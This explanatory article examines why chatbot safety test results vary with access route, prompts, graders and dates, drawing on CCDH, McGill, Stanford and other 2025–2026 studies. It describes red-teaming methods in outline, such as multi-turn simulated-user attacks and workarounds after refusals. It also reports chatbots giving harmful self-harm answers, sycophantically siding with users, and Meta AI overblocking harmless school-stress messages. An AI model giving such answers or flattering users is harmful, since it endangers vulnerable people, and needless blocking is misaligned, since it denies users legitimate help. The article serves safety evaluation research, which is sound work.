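# Limits of one-off chatbot safety tests: how test design, setting and access method change the results

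## What a chatbot safety test measures

In a chatbot safety test, researchers send risky messages to a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and count how often it answers badly. The messages might concern self-harm, drugs, extremism or any other subject where a bad answer could get someone hurt. Nonprofits, universities and the AI companies themselves run these tests. Most tests produce a percentage, which is usually what newspapers print.

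*The Illusion of AI Safety*, an October 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, compared GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched that August, with its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, CCDH researchers sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, accused OpenAI of trading safety for engagement.

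Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* quotes OpenAI's response, a statement to The Guardian. The company objected that CCDH had used GPT-5 through the API, the programming interface through which developers and most researchers send text to a model. The ChatGPT app, where ordinary users use GPT-5 in a browser or on a phone, has further safeguards. OpenAI added that the test took place before early October, when it introduced an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing to safer models, and parental controls.

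### What the two sides' points establish

CCDH's figures show only that, on these prompts and through the API, GPT-5 gave more answers that CCDH's researchers considered harmful than GPT-4o did. CCDH gave both models the same prompts, so an unusually provocative list can't by itself explain the difference. But the difference is only 11 answers out of 120, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

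The gap in follow-up offers is far too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret because an offer to continue may lead to a better or worse answer. In another CCDH test, ChatGPT ended one harmful answer about dieting by offering a less extreme plan.

The public argument was broader. Ahmed spoke of an "upgrade" that had increased the potential for harm, and MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarised the finding on October 14 as one about GPT-5 inside ChatGPT. A test through the API can't directly show how GPT-5 behaves there. OpenAI had a point on this, because parental controls, for example, don't affect prompts that a researcher sends through the API.

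But OpenAI's point doesn't show that the app was safe, or even how much safer it was. The statement that Landymore quotes gives no failure rate for the app on the prompts used by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). There is also some evidence that the app gave harmful answers. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations that CCDH researchers held with ChatGPT-5 on September 16, 2025, using the account of an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They got enough harmful answers to report the 20 worst to OpenAI. In some cases they had to persuade the chatbot to answer, and they didn't publish a count of the harmless answers, so the failure rate can't be calculated. But the conversations show that such failures didn't happen only through the API.

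The objection about dates is better supported because OpenAI documented the change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version that replaced it on October 3. On OpenAI's test of requests for self-harm instructions, the share of answers that broke no policy rose from 80.5% to 89%. OpenAI chose those prompts to be hard and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. By the time CCDH published, its result probably described an outdated version of the app's model, if it described that model at all. The result could still fairly describe how GPT-5 behaved before October.

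### The trained model, the API service and the app

The quarrel over the API makes more sense once one separates the layers that a test can reach. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study of four chatbots, set out three:

- The trained model. During training, a company teaches the model to turn down some requests and to handle others with care. Every product built on that model inherits this behaviour.
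- The API service. This is the model in the thinnest wrapping that the company sells. It may include filters on what goes in and what comes out.
- The app. Here the company adds a product layer, which can include further filters, routing between models, tools, memory and age controls. It also usually adds a system prompt, meaning instructions that a company or developer places before the user's text and that the user normally doesn't see.

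Outsiders can rarely test a commercial model on its own, so Steel and colleagues reasonably treat the API as the closest available stand-in. API results also matter directly to people who use third-party apps built on the same model, since those apps may lack the protections that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT.

Some failures occur only in the app. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. A researcher using the API could not have found this failure, because the API has no linked parent accounts.

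An app result has a different weakness because it reflects the whole product at once. If the app refuses a request, a tester often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The app may also use a different model from the API. When Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, the app mostly served a weaker model than the one they had called through the API, and occasionally a stronger one. They therefore could not say whether the product layer or the model accounted for the different results. The *served model* is the version that produced an answer, whatever name appears on the screen.

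It is also unclear which GPT-5 model CCDH compared with GPT-4o, because "GPT-5" is the name of a family and Landymore and Quinn both write simply "GPT-5". In its system card for GPT-5, the document that describes a model's testing and safeguards, OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, while the API gives developers direct access to the "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. If CCDH used one of the thinking models, it did not compare GPT-4o with its direct replacement.

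### A test from start to finish

An earlier study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), *Fake Friend* (2025), is a good example because the group published its method in detail. *Fake Friend* examined what ChatGPT would tell vulnerable 13-year-olds. The researchers chose to ask about a product and a kind of user, while another team might have asked about a model.

The researchers then invented three teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on weight loss and one curious about alcohol and drugs, and wrote 20 prompts for each. They drew on earlier research and online forums. The 60 prompts range from outright requests for dangerous instructions to factual questions that a health website might answer. A list with more of the milder questions could have produced a quite different percentage from the same chatbot.

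The researchers reached the chatbot through both of the usual access routes, the app and the API. For the app, they opened free accounts, registered the users as 13-year-olds in the United States, and kept the default settings except the one that lets OpenAI train on the conversations. For the API, they chose the model name that seemed closest to the model the app was using. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. API users have to consider such settings, which the company mostly chooses for app users.

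The researchers also ran the conversations in two ways. Through the API, they sent each prompt 20 times and scored every reply. This is a single-turn test, because each conversation consists of one message and one reply. In the app, they ran a multi-turn test, using each persona's account to hold a conversation for up to two hours. They followed ChatGPT's suggestions when these seemed likely to lead to new harmful content, and tried simple workarounds when it refused. People played the teenagers in this study, but many larger studies use a simulated user, which is a model instructed to play the human side of the conversation.

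A person, a classifier or another model then decides which answers count as failures. CCDH's researchers labelled all 1,200 API answers by hand, marking as harmful any that could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and they resolved disagreements in discussion with a third. For the September test on the Irish account, CCDH used a somewhat different rule, which also counted answers that presented self-harm or eating disorders as positive or normal. OpenAI uses models as graders and scores answers against its own policies. An answer could therefore be "harmful" in a CCDH report but not "unsafe" in an OpenAI document, or the reverse.

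The grader's rule matters more for GPT-5 than for older models. OpenAI had introduced an approach it calls safe completion, in which the model tries to give as much help as it safely can where an older model might have refused. The resulting answer may contain both a warning and some risky information. CCDH regarded such warnings as a token gesture, but a grader who gave them more credit could reach a lower failure rate from the same text.

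The last step is arithmetic. A failure rate is the share of answers or conversations that the grader scored as unsafe under a stated rule. In the API half of *Fake Friend*, 638 of 1,200 answers were harmful, or 53%. The same data also give a second rate. If the unit is the prompt, and a prompt fails when at least one of its 20 answers is harmful, then 36 of 60 failed, or 60%. (In the app, under rather different conditions, the figure was 45 of 60.)

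All 638 harmful answers in the API test came from 36 prompts. ChatGPT answered those prompts 720 times in total, so it failed on them about 89% of the time. It never failed on the other 24 prompts in 20 tries each. For most prompts, the result was nearly the same on every try, so the overall harmful rate of 53% mainly reflects how many prompts of each kind were on the list, rather than the chance of a harmful answer to any given risky question.

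Averages over several chatbots can also hide large differences between them. Steel and colleagues ran 420 multi-turn attacks, and 145 succeeded, or 35% overall. The success rate for individual systems ranged from under 2% to about two-thirds.

### What a failure rate belongs to

A failure rate depends on the combination of served model, access route, settings, prompts, conversation method, grader and date. The chatbot's name identifies only part of this combination, so two tests of ChatGPT can both be sound and still report different failure rates.

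CCDH, for example, changed its test between August and October 2025. In August the group reported 53% for GPT-4o, based on 60 prompts with 20 answers each. In October it reported 43% for GPT-4o and 53% for GPT-5, based on 120 prompts with one answer each per model. The percentages alone don't show whether GPT-4o improved by ten points in two months, a gain that GPT-5 then undid, or whether GPT-4o's lower figure came from the change in questions.

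In November 2026 the group added to the series, reporting that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple workarounds, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The article prints the group's name as "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The difference between this 41% and the earlier 53% does not show that ChatGPT became safer. Such results also have consequences outside research. According to the same article, the group says its *Fake Friend* work is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

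Researchers use three terms to discuss whether a measured rate will hold beyond the original test. *Test–retest agreement* is the chance that two runs of the same item under the same conditions get the same score. *Drift* is a change over time in the behaviour of a chatbot whose name stays the same. *Context validity* is whether a result measured in one setting holds in another.

In its reply to CCDH, OpenAI claimed that an API result does not hold for the app, which is a claim about context validity, and that a result from before October does not hold afterwards, which is a claim about drift. Testing both claims would require running the same 120 prompts in the app, on accounts like those of the users in question and with the same labelling rule, on both the pre-October version and its replacement. OpenAI had withdrawn the earlier version as the app's default by the time the argument began,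 so an outside researcher could test only the replacement.

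## Testing through the app and through the API

To learn how much the access route matters, researchers have to send the same messages through the app and the API at about the same time. Several teams did so in 2026 and found that the route often changed the result, which supports part of OpenAI's objection to the CCDH test. For some questions, a chatbot answered every time through the API and never in the app. But the app did not always do better, and how much it helped varied greatly between chatbots.

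### Suicide-related questions by both routes

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 questions from the team's earlier work. Thirteen mental health clinicians had rated how much harm a direct answer to each question might do, from very low to very high. The lowest-risk questions are about suicide statistics, while the highest-risk ones are about what makes an attempt more likely to be fatal. In March 2026 the team sent each question to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 responses.

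In the app tests, a program typed the questions into each company's website. It opened a fresh browser session for each run, with memory switched off where possible. The team also collected 330 responses by hand to check that the automation didn't change the answers, and found almost the same pattern. In the API tests, the team sent no system prompt and added no safeguards of their own.

They then counted "direct" answers, which gave specific information on the question. Refusals, vague safety messages and responses that only redirected the user to a crisis line did not count. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the responses and agreed with human coders on 289 of 300 sampled responses.

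Overall, the chatbots answered directly 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% of the time in the app. They nearly always answered low-risk questions both ways, but the gap was larger for riskier questions. They directly answered 80.1% of high-risk questions through the API and 48.4% in the app. For very-high-risk questions, the rates were 24.8% through the API and 4.6% in the app.

The table breaks this down by chatbot, using the counts that Cantor and colleagues published for each question. Each overall figure is based on 3,000 responses, and each very-high-risk figure on 600.

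| Chatbot | All questions, API | All questions, app | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 62.5% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude | 87.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini | 71.0% | 76.7% | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok | 81.7% | 47.3% | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 80.0% | 55.5% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

The Claude, Grok and Llama apps were much more restrictive than their APIs. Gemini's app gave slightly more direct answers than its API, and the team ran a further test to confirm that default filters on Google's API did not explain this.

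ChatGPT's app was slightly more restrictive than its API overall, but less restrictive on the most dangerous questions, where the app gave 35 direct answers in 600 tries, compared with one through the API. Testing only the API would have produced a failure rate near zero on these questions. The difference may come from Microsoft's cloud service, which the team used to access ChatGPT's API. They accessed Claude's API through Amazon's service and compared a sample of the responses with those from Anthropic's own API to make sure Amazon's service wasn't adding a filter, but the main text describes no such check for Microsoft's service.

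Three of the six very-high-risk questions produced all 743 direct answers through the API, and one of them, about firearms, produced 396. The other three ask outright how to make sure that an attempt succeeds. No chatbot answered those directly through the API, and in the apps only Gemini did, three times. The 20-point gap between the API and the apps therefore depends on three borderline questions, and another three might have produced a very different gap.

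Cantor and colleagues warn against treating every direct answer as a safety failure. Grok answered two questions directly every time through the API and never in the app. In one, a user mentioned having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. In the other, the user asked what to recommend to someone else with such thoughts. A direct answer to either might include a crisis number and encouragement to call it, which is what a clinician would want. Cantor and colleagues add that a refusal to engage may itself do harm. They are mainly concerned about the questions on how lethal a method is. The rates of direct answers to those questions, 47.7% through the API and 23.9% in the app, are a better guide to the safety difference than the overall figures.

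### Why the odds ratio is 0.48 or 0.09

Cantor and colleagues summarise the effect of the access route with an odds ratio of 0.09, which looks like a much larger effect than a fall from 77% to 62%. The odds of a direct answer are the number of direct answers divided by the number of other responses. From the raw totals, the odds were 3.42 through the API (11,609 to 3,391) and 1.64 in the app (9,325 to 5,675). Dividing the app's odds by the API's gives an odds ratio of 0.48.

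The figure of 0.09 comes from a regression model that compares the routes for the same question and the same chatbot. For question $j$, chatbot $k$ and route $m$, with $p_{jkm}$ as the chance of a direct answer, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{jkm}}{1-p_{jkm}} = \beta_0 + \text{chatbot}_k + \text{route}_m + \text{risk}_j + u_j$$

where $\text{risk}_j$ is the effect of the question's risk category and $u_j$ allows each question to be easier or harder to get answered than others in its category. The route term translates into an odds ratio of 0.09.

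Adjustment changed the odds ratio here because odds ratios don't average the way percentages do, a property statisticians call noncollapsibility. In many studies, adjustment changes a result because the two groups differed to begin with, but in this one the team sent every question equally often by both routes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot answers three questions 99.9%, 77% and 1% of the time through the API, and that the app multiplies the odds of an answer by 0.09 for each question. The rates in the app are then 98.9%, 23.2% and 0.1%. Only the middle rate changes much, because the first started very close to 100% and the last was already near zero. The average falls from 59.3% to 40.7%, and the odds ratio between those averages is 0.47, even though the ratio for each question is 0.09.

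Cantor and colleagues' questions resemble this example. The chatbots answered many of them nearly every time and a few almost never, both through the app and through the API. These questions pull the pooled odds ratio towards 1.

Both figures are correct, but neither is easy to interpret, and 0.09 is especially easy to misread. The app answered about four-fifths as often as the API, not a tenth as often. The percentages are more useful for most purposes, and the team also provides adjusted ones. In a second version of their model, the API's rate was higher than the app's by 3 percentage points for low-risk questions, 13 for medium-risk, 24 for high-risk and 16 for very-high-risk.

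The ratio of 0.09 also averages over five chatbots that behaved quite differently, including one for which the effect was reversed. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.08 to 0.10, is too narrow for generalising to other questions. The statistical model treats the 100 repeats of a question as separate evidence, but in about three-quarters of the 300 combinations of question, chatbot and route, either all 100 responses were direct or none were, so the repeats added little information. The interval would probably be much wider if it reflected how much the route's effect varied across questions and chatbots.

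### When the app runs a different model

Cantor and colleagues take their results to mean that safety in these products depends heavily on what the companies add to the app. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if the app and the API were running different models. The same possibility kept Steel and colleagues from explaining ChatGPT's results in the McGill audit.

In each of the audit's 420 attacks, a model played the user. It opened with a harmless topic, such as coping with school pressure, and worked towards a harmful objective in up to 20 turns. The team wrote ten objectives, based on six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian online safety bill, and ran each up to three times in English and in French. This gave 60 valid attacks for each product and route.

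Through the API, 37 of the 60 attacks on ChatGPT succeeded (62%), compared with 23 (38%) in the app. If the attacks were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times. But the API attacks went to a model named GPT-5.3-chat, while the team's free account in the app got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the larger GPT-5.5 the other 7%.

Steel and colleagues chose GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities lie between those of the two models in the app. The choice was sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a model with intermediate abilities may not be intermediate in safety. A small model could even seem safer because it writes worse answers. The audit counted an attack as successful only if the harmful answer was both convincing and specific, so a vague answer from a weak model could be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

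To separate the effect of ChatGPT's safeguards from that of the model, a researcher would have to test the same model through both the app and the API, and only OpenAI can guarantee that both serve the same one. The audit team also used OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to AI companies or other hosts, so the audit's API results may differ slightly from those of OpenAI's own API.

The lower rate in ChatGPT's app did not extend to every kind of harm. Attacks seeking help to make fake intimate images of a real person succeeded six times out of six through both the API and the app. Attacks involving the bullying of children succeeded six times out of six through the API and four out of six through the app. These numbers are too small to give precise rates, but they show that whatever protected the app elsewhere did little in these cases.

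Gemini did no better in the app than through the API. Attacks succeeded in 40 of 60 app conversations (67%) and 37 of 60 API conversations (62%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's app also switched between two models, so a real safeguard in the app may have offset the effect of a weaker model. But Gemini was also the exception in Cantor and colleagues' study, which used single questions, a different scoring rule and different accounts. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that Gemini's app added little protection over its API in the first half of 2026, at least on the subjects tested.

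Meta AI is harder to compare because Meta had no public API for it at the time, so Steel and colleagues tested only the app. There, 3 of 60 attacks succeeded (5%), and a filter blocked the conversation in 87% of the attacks. The filter worked well against determined attackers, but it mostly reacted to their harmless opening messages, before they had asked for anything dangerous. A teenager with an ordinary question about school stress might well be blocked too. In the self-harm conversations, the block usually came before Meta AI could offer a crisis line. The audit's headline rate doesn't reflect either problem because it counts only harmful answers.

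Two studies of Claude's API produced very different results. In the McGill audit, it was the most resistant system tested, with 1 successful attack in 60. In the app, 4 attacks succeeded, too few for a meaningful comparison. In Cantor and colleagues' study, Claude's API had the highest rate of direct answers to very-high-risk questions, at 48%. The two teams used different Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and answering a factual question about lethality is a different test from resisting a long attempt at manipulation. A reporter who had read only one of the studies could therefore describe Claude's API as either the safest or the least safe system.

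### Accuracy, consistency and sycophancy

Testing through the app instead of the API can change more than refusals. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) at Stanford studied other behaviours and controlled the comparison more tightly. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used paid accounts, which let them select a model by name, and matched each model with the closest one in the API.

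Wang and colleagues also controlled for timing, since an update between an API test in March and an app test in May might explain any difference in the results. Their software waited until every session had a fresh chat open and the question ready, then submitted it through both the app and the API within seconds. They switched off memory and tools such as web search. Gemini's search could not be switched off, so they told the chatbot not to use it, with identical wording in the app and the API. They repeated every question five times and scored all the answers the same way.

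Most of their nine benchmarks consist of science exam questions, maths problems, common-sense puzzles and similar tasks, which do not measure safety. Current models score near the top on these, and the authors chose them partly for that reason, since a drop in the app would stand out. Three others, on social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), come closer to the risks that users face.

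Averaged over all nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app on average, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Scores were higher in the app for 7 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. One of these involved a safety-related benchmark, on which GPT 5.3 Instant gave unbiased answers 93.9% of the time in the app and 91.5% through the API.

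Wang and colleagues compare the gap between app and API scores with the difference between two versions of ChatGPT's model. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the gap averaged about 5 points, while GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API. The team describes the gap as being as bad as a downgrade to an older version. That is a little misleading, because they ran GPT 5.4 without its reasoning mode for the version comparison, and it scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine benchmarks. The comparison does show that the access route can matter as much as the choice between two neighbouring versions, which buyers and journalists pay attention to.

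The app was also less consistent. To measure test–retest agreement, the team compared every pair of the five runs of a question and counted a pair as agreeing if both answers were right or both were wrong. If a system gets a question right four times out of five, six of the ten pairs agree, so its agreement on that question is 60%. Average agreement over all questions was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app, so a test that asks each question only once is somewhat less reliable in the app. In the worst case, GPT 5.4 Thinking on a set of common-sense puzzles, agreement fell from 95.9% through the API to 77.5% in the app.

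#### Sycophancy

The largest difference was in sycophancy. The benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the writer of each original post was not at fault. A second version of each post reverses the situation so that the writer is at fault. The benchmark counts a pair as sycophantic if the chatbot sides with the writer both times, since it is then evidently agreeing with whoever is asking.

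The seven systems avoided sycophancy in 79.1% of pairs through the API and 67.2% in the app. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the biggest drop, from 72.6% to 44.2%. Only GPT 5.3 Instant scored better in the app, and its 3-point gain could be chance.

This result matters for safety because counting refusals would not detect it. A chatbot can refuse every request for dangerous instructions and still assure a user that a cruel or reckless decision was justified. However, taking someone's side in a Reddit quarrel is much less serious than encouraging self-harm, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether one predicts the other.

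#### Rankings

The route also changed how the systems ranked. For each benchmark, the team ranked the seven systems by API score and again by app score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks and ranged from 0.07 to 0.96.

For sycophancy it was 0.50. GPT 5.3 Instant came last of the seven through the API and third in the app, while the faster Gemini setting fell from second place to fifth. Someone looking for a less sycophantic chatbot could have made quite a different choice depending on which ranking they saw.

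Some of the change in ranking between the app and the API is probably noise. On some benchmarks, all seven systems scored within about four points of each other, so small random differences would change the order even between two tests through the same route. The order hardly changed where the scores were further apart, as on the factual benchmark. A large difference between two chatbots is therefore more likely than a small one to show up in both the app and the API.

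Wang and colleagues can't say what caused the gaps. They could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same version of a model, even when the names matched. Adding system prompts and changing settings in the API did not reliably reproduce the app's behaviour. Their design largely rules out differences in timing, memory, tools or scoring as the cause.

### A dispute over election answers

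Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a company again objected that critics had used the API. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of how AI products answer voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reported the interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and sent them, in the same wording, to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and two features of Google Search. By late October they had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

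In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers to questions about how and when to vote contained wrong or outdated information. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude did worst, giving a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers in an internal test and found them comparable.

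Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the access method could affect answers to election questions. A model that cannot search the web has to rely on its training data, which may contain the deadlines for an earlier election. The company decides when the chatbot searches in the app, but a developer using the API normally has to switch search on. Anthropic reported in an earlier update on its election safeguards that two of its models had searched the web for 92% and 95% of a set of questions about the midterms, and presented this as evidence that users would get current information. If the researchers had left search off, they would have tested Claude without the feature that Anthropic was relying on.

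Some evidence counts against this explanation. The researchers counted more than 1.5 million citations, or about ten per answer, so most of the products must have been searching for sources. But ten is an average across all seven products, so it doesn't show whether Claude was searching.

The nonprofit's reply rests on a direct comparison, which is the best way to answer an objection about the access route. Taken at face value, it is also fairly strong evidence. For Claude to match ChatGPT, its error rate in the app would have to be less than a third of the reported rate, and two rates that far apart would not be called comparable. But the accounts of the dispute don't give the error rates for the two routes, the number of questions compared, or how close the results had to be. Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive and, like OpenAI in its answer to CCDH, gave no error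 rate for its app.

If the researchers tested some products through the API and others through their public websites, the ranking would also mix differences between companies with differences between access routes. Gardner's summary does not describe the route used for each product. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that mixing routes could change the order of products with similar scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between one in three and one in ten.

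Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai, its consumer site, to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. An API test that left out those instructions could not show whether the change made those answers better or worse. Such changes affect many people. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai are specifically about elections or voting. That figure excludes people who ask Claude such questions through other companies' apps.

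### Which route to test

In these studies, the app often refused more than the API but was not always safer. On questions about suicide, Claude, Grok and Llama were far more restrictive in the app, but Gemini was not, and neither was ChatGPT on the most dangerous of those questions. In the sycophancy test, the app was usually worse. These mixed results are not very surprising, because companies build their filters for particular dangers, and a filter that stops a conversation about suicide does not stop a chatbot from always taking the user's side.

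For this reason, a reader can't estimate the failure rate in the app by lowering the API rate by some standard amount. The later evidence also doesn't show that the ChatGPT app would have done much better than the API in CCDH's test. On Cantor and colleagues' questions, ChatGPT's overall rate of direct answers was only four percentage points lower in the app than through the API, the smallest gap of the five chatbots. The McGill audit found a larger difference, but the app was running a different model. Both studies used later models than the one CCDH tested, so neither can show what the app would have done in 2025.

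The main argument for testing the app is that it is what most people use. If OpenAI gives free users a smaller model, those users are exposed to that model's failures, whatever the API might have returned. Steel and colleagues argue that the law should regulate the finished product, including the company's choice of model, and the Canadian bill covers consumer chatbots directly. Steel and colleagues could not separate ChatGPT's model from its safeguards, which makes their result harder to explain. On this view, that matters much less for deciding whether the product is safe enough, because a parent doesn't need to know which component failed.

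Testing through the app is slow and awkward. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' systems, and they warn that the companies' terms of service may forbid automated testing. A program that reads a website can also stop working when the company redesigns the page. The API is cheaper and easier to automate. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on some 26,000 requests, which covered all the API attacks and the scoring of every conversation in the audit. Researchers can also often request a specific dated version of a model through the API and return to it later, as long as the company keeps it available.

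The more important reason to test the API is that other companies use it to build products, including companion chatbots, educational tools for children and video game characters. Cantor and colleagues describe a child telling a game character about having suicidal thoughts, a conversation the game's developer never planned for. For such products, the API rate is more informative than the app rate, and a company that responds to an API test by citing its app's results has not addressed the risk.

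Developers can make a model less safe as well as safer, so the API's level of safety is not always the minimum for these products, although Steel and colleagues call it the "floor" for all of them. The term is accurate for a developer who passes messages straight to the model and adds nothing. But a companion app might, for instance, instruct the model to stay in character and never break the mood, which could make it less safe than the plain API. The audit did not test any third-party apps. Cantor and colleagues expect apps with their own system prompts to fall between the API and the company's app, but they did not test any either. Someone who wants to know whether a particular game or companion chatbot is safe still has to test that product.

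Other teams have compared the app and the API in more specialised settings. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between them in long conversations, and Lipphardt and colleagues examined how each moderates content. Most published tests, though, report results from only one, and the simplest improvement would be to repeat a sample of the questions through the other. A few hundred responses would be enough to reveal gaps as large as those for Claude or Grok.

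Cantor and colleagues propose that companies give researchers a stable connection to the consumer product itself, with all its safeguards in place. Researchers could then test the app roughly as quickly and conveniently as they can test through the API. They would still have to check the connection against the ordinary app from time to time, since a company could let the two become different without telling anyone.

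## System prompts, accounts and languages

Researchers would have less need for special access to the consumer product if they could reproduce it by sending the API the hidden instructions and settings that the company uses in its app. Wang and colleagues tried this as part of their Stanford study, with little success. Some of what the app adds also depends on account information, such as the user's registered age, subscription and past conversations, which a plain API request does not include.

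### How a system prompt enters the model's input

Each time a chatbot answers, its model receives a single sequence of text. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the earlier messages in the conversation and then the user's new message, with special markers showing where each part begins. Companies train the model to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. But both reach the model as text, and the model sometimes follows the user's message instead.

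The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities that it calculates from everything before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is

$$P_\theta(y \mid s, h, x) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid s, h, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained model, $s$ for the system prompt, $h$ for the earlier conversation and $x$ for the new message. Two products can run the same model and receive the same message, and still answer differently because $s$ differs.

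Suppose a teenager writes that everyone at school would be happier without them. In the company's own app, the system prompt may contain pages of instructions, including what to do when a user seems to be in danger. In a companion app, it might describe a devoted character who never breaks role. A researcher who calls the API can leave the system prompt empty, so the answer depends only on the model's training and any filters on the API.

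Saved memories and search results work much like a system prompt because the app typically copies them into the sequence as text. By contrast, a filter checks the message or the answer separately and can block either, and a router decides which model receives the sequence. Copying a company's system prompt into an API request therefore reproduces only one of the things the app adds.

### Copying the app's instructions into the API

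Wang and colleagues found publicly circulating versions of the companies' system prompts for five of their seven systems. They placed each prompt before the same questions and reran all nine benchmarks through the API. They warn that these prompts may be incomplete or out of date.

Adding the system prompt made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's. For these five systems, test–retest agreement was 97.2% through the plain API, 95.4% through the API with the system prompt, and 94.8% in the app. The remaining 0.6-point difference could easily be chance. Even with similar consistency, the API and the app could give different answers.

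Adding the system prompt to the API hardly changed the gap in accuracy between the API and the app. Wang and colleagues report a mean absolute gap of 6.5 percentage points without the system prompt and 6.4 points with it. "Absolute" means that they ignored the direction of each gap, so a higher score in one place could not cancel out a lower score in another. The gap remained statistically significant in 22 of the 45 combinations of system and benchmark.

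A simple average of the published gaps for the 45 combinations is smaller, at 3.8 points before adding the system prompt and 4.2 after, so the paper's averages must have been calculated differently. The conclusion is the same either way. Adding the system prompt brought 28 of the combinations closer to the app and moved 17 further away. The biggest failure was GPT 5.3 Instant on a set of sentence-completion puzzles, where its score fell from 88% to 63%, compared with 91% in the app.

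#### The effect on sycophancy

The sycophancy benchmark has several large effects in opposite directions, which an average close to zero can hide. The table gives the share of pairs in which each system did not side with the writer either time, so higher is better.

| System | Plain API | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
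| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The system prompt explains the app's behaviour well for GPT 5.4 Thinking. It shifts Gemini's behaviour too far to match the app's, and shifts Claude Opus's in the wrong direction. The circulated Claude text may have been out of date, or another part of the Claude app may have the opposite effect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

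Adding a system prompt took Gemini from the least sycophantic of the five systems to the most, a change of 30 points. The benchmark has only 100 pairs, but each system went through them five times, and chance would not produce a change that large.

Wang and colleagues did not measure refusals or harmful answers, so their figures can't be used to correct a result like the one the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) obtained through the API in 2025. Sycophancy is also a matter of tone and judgement, which a few lines of instructions may change more easily than a trained refusal. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a system prompt doesn't affect safety.

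### Temperature and reasoning

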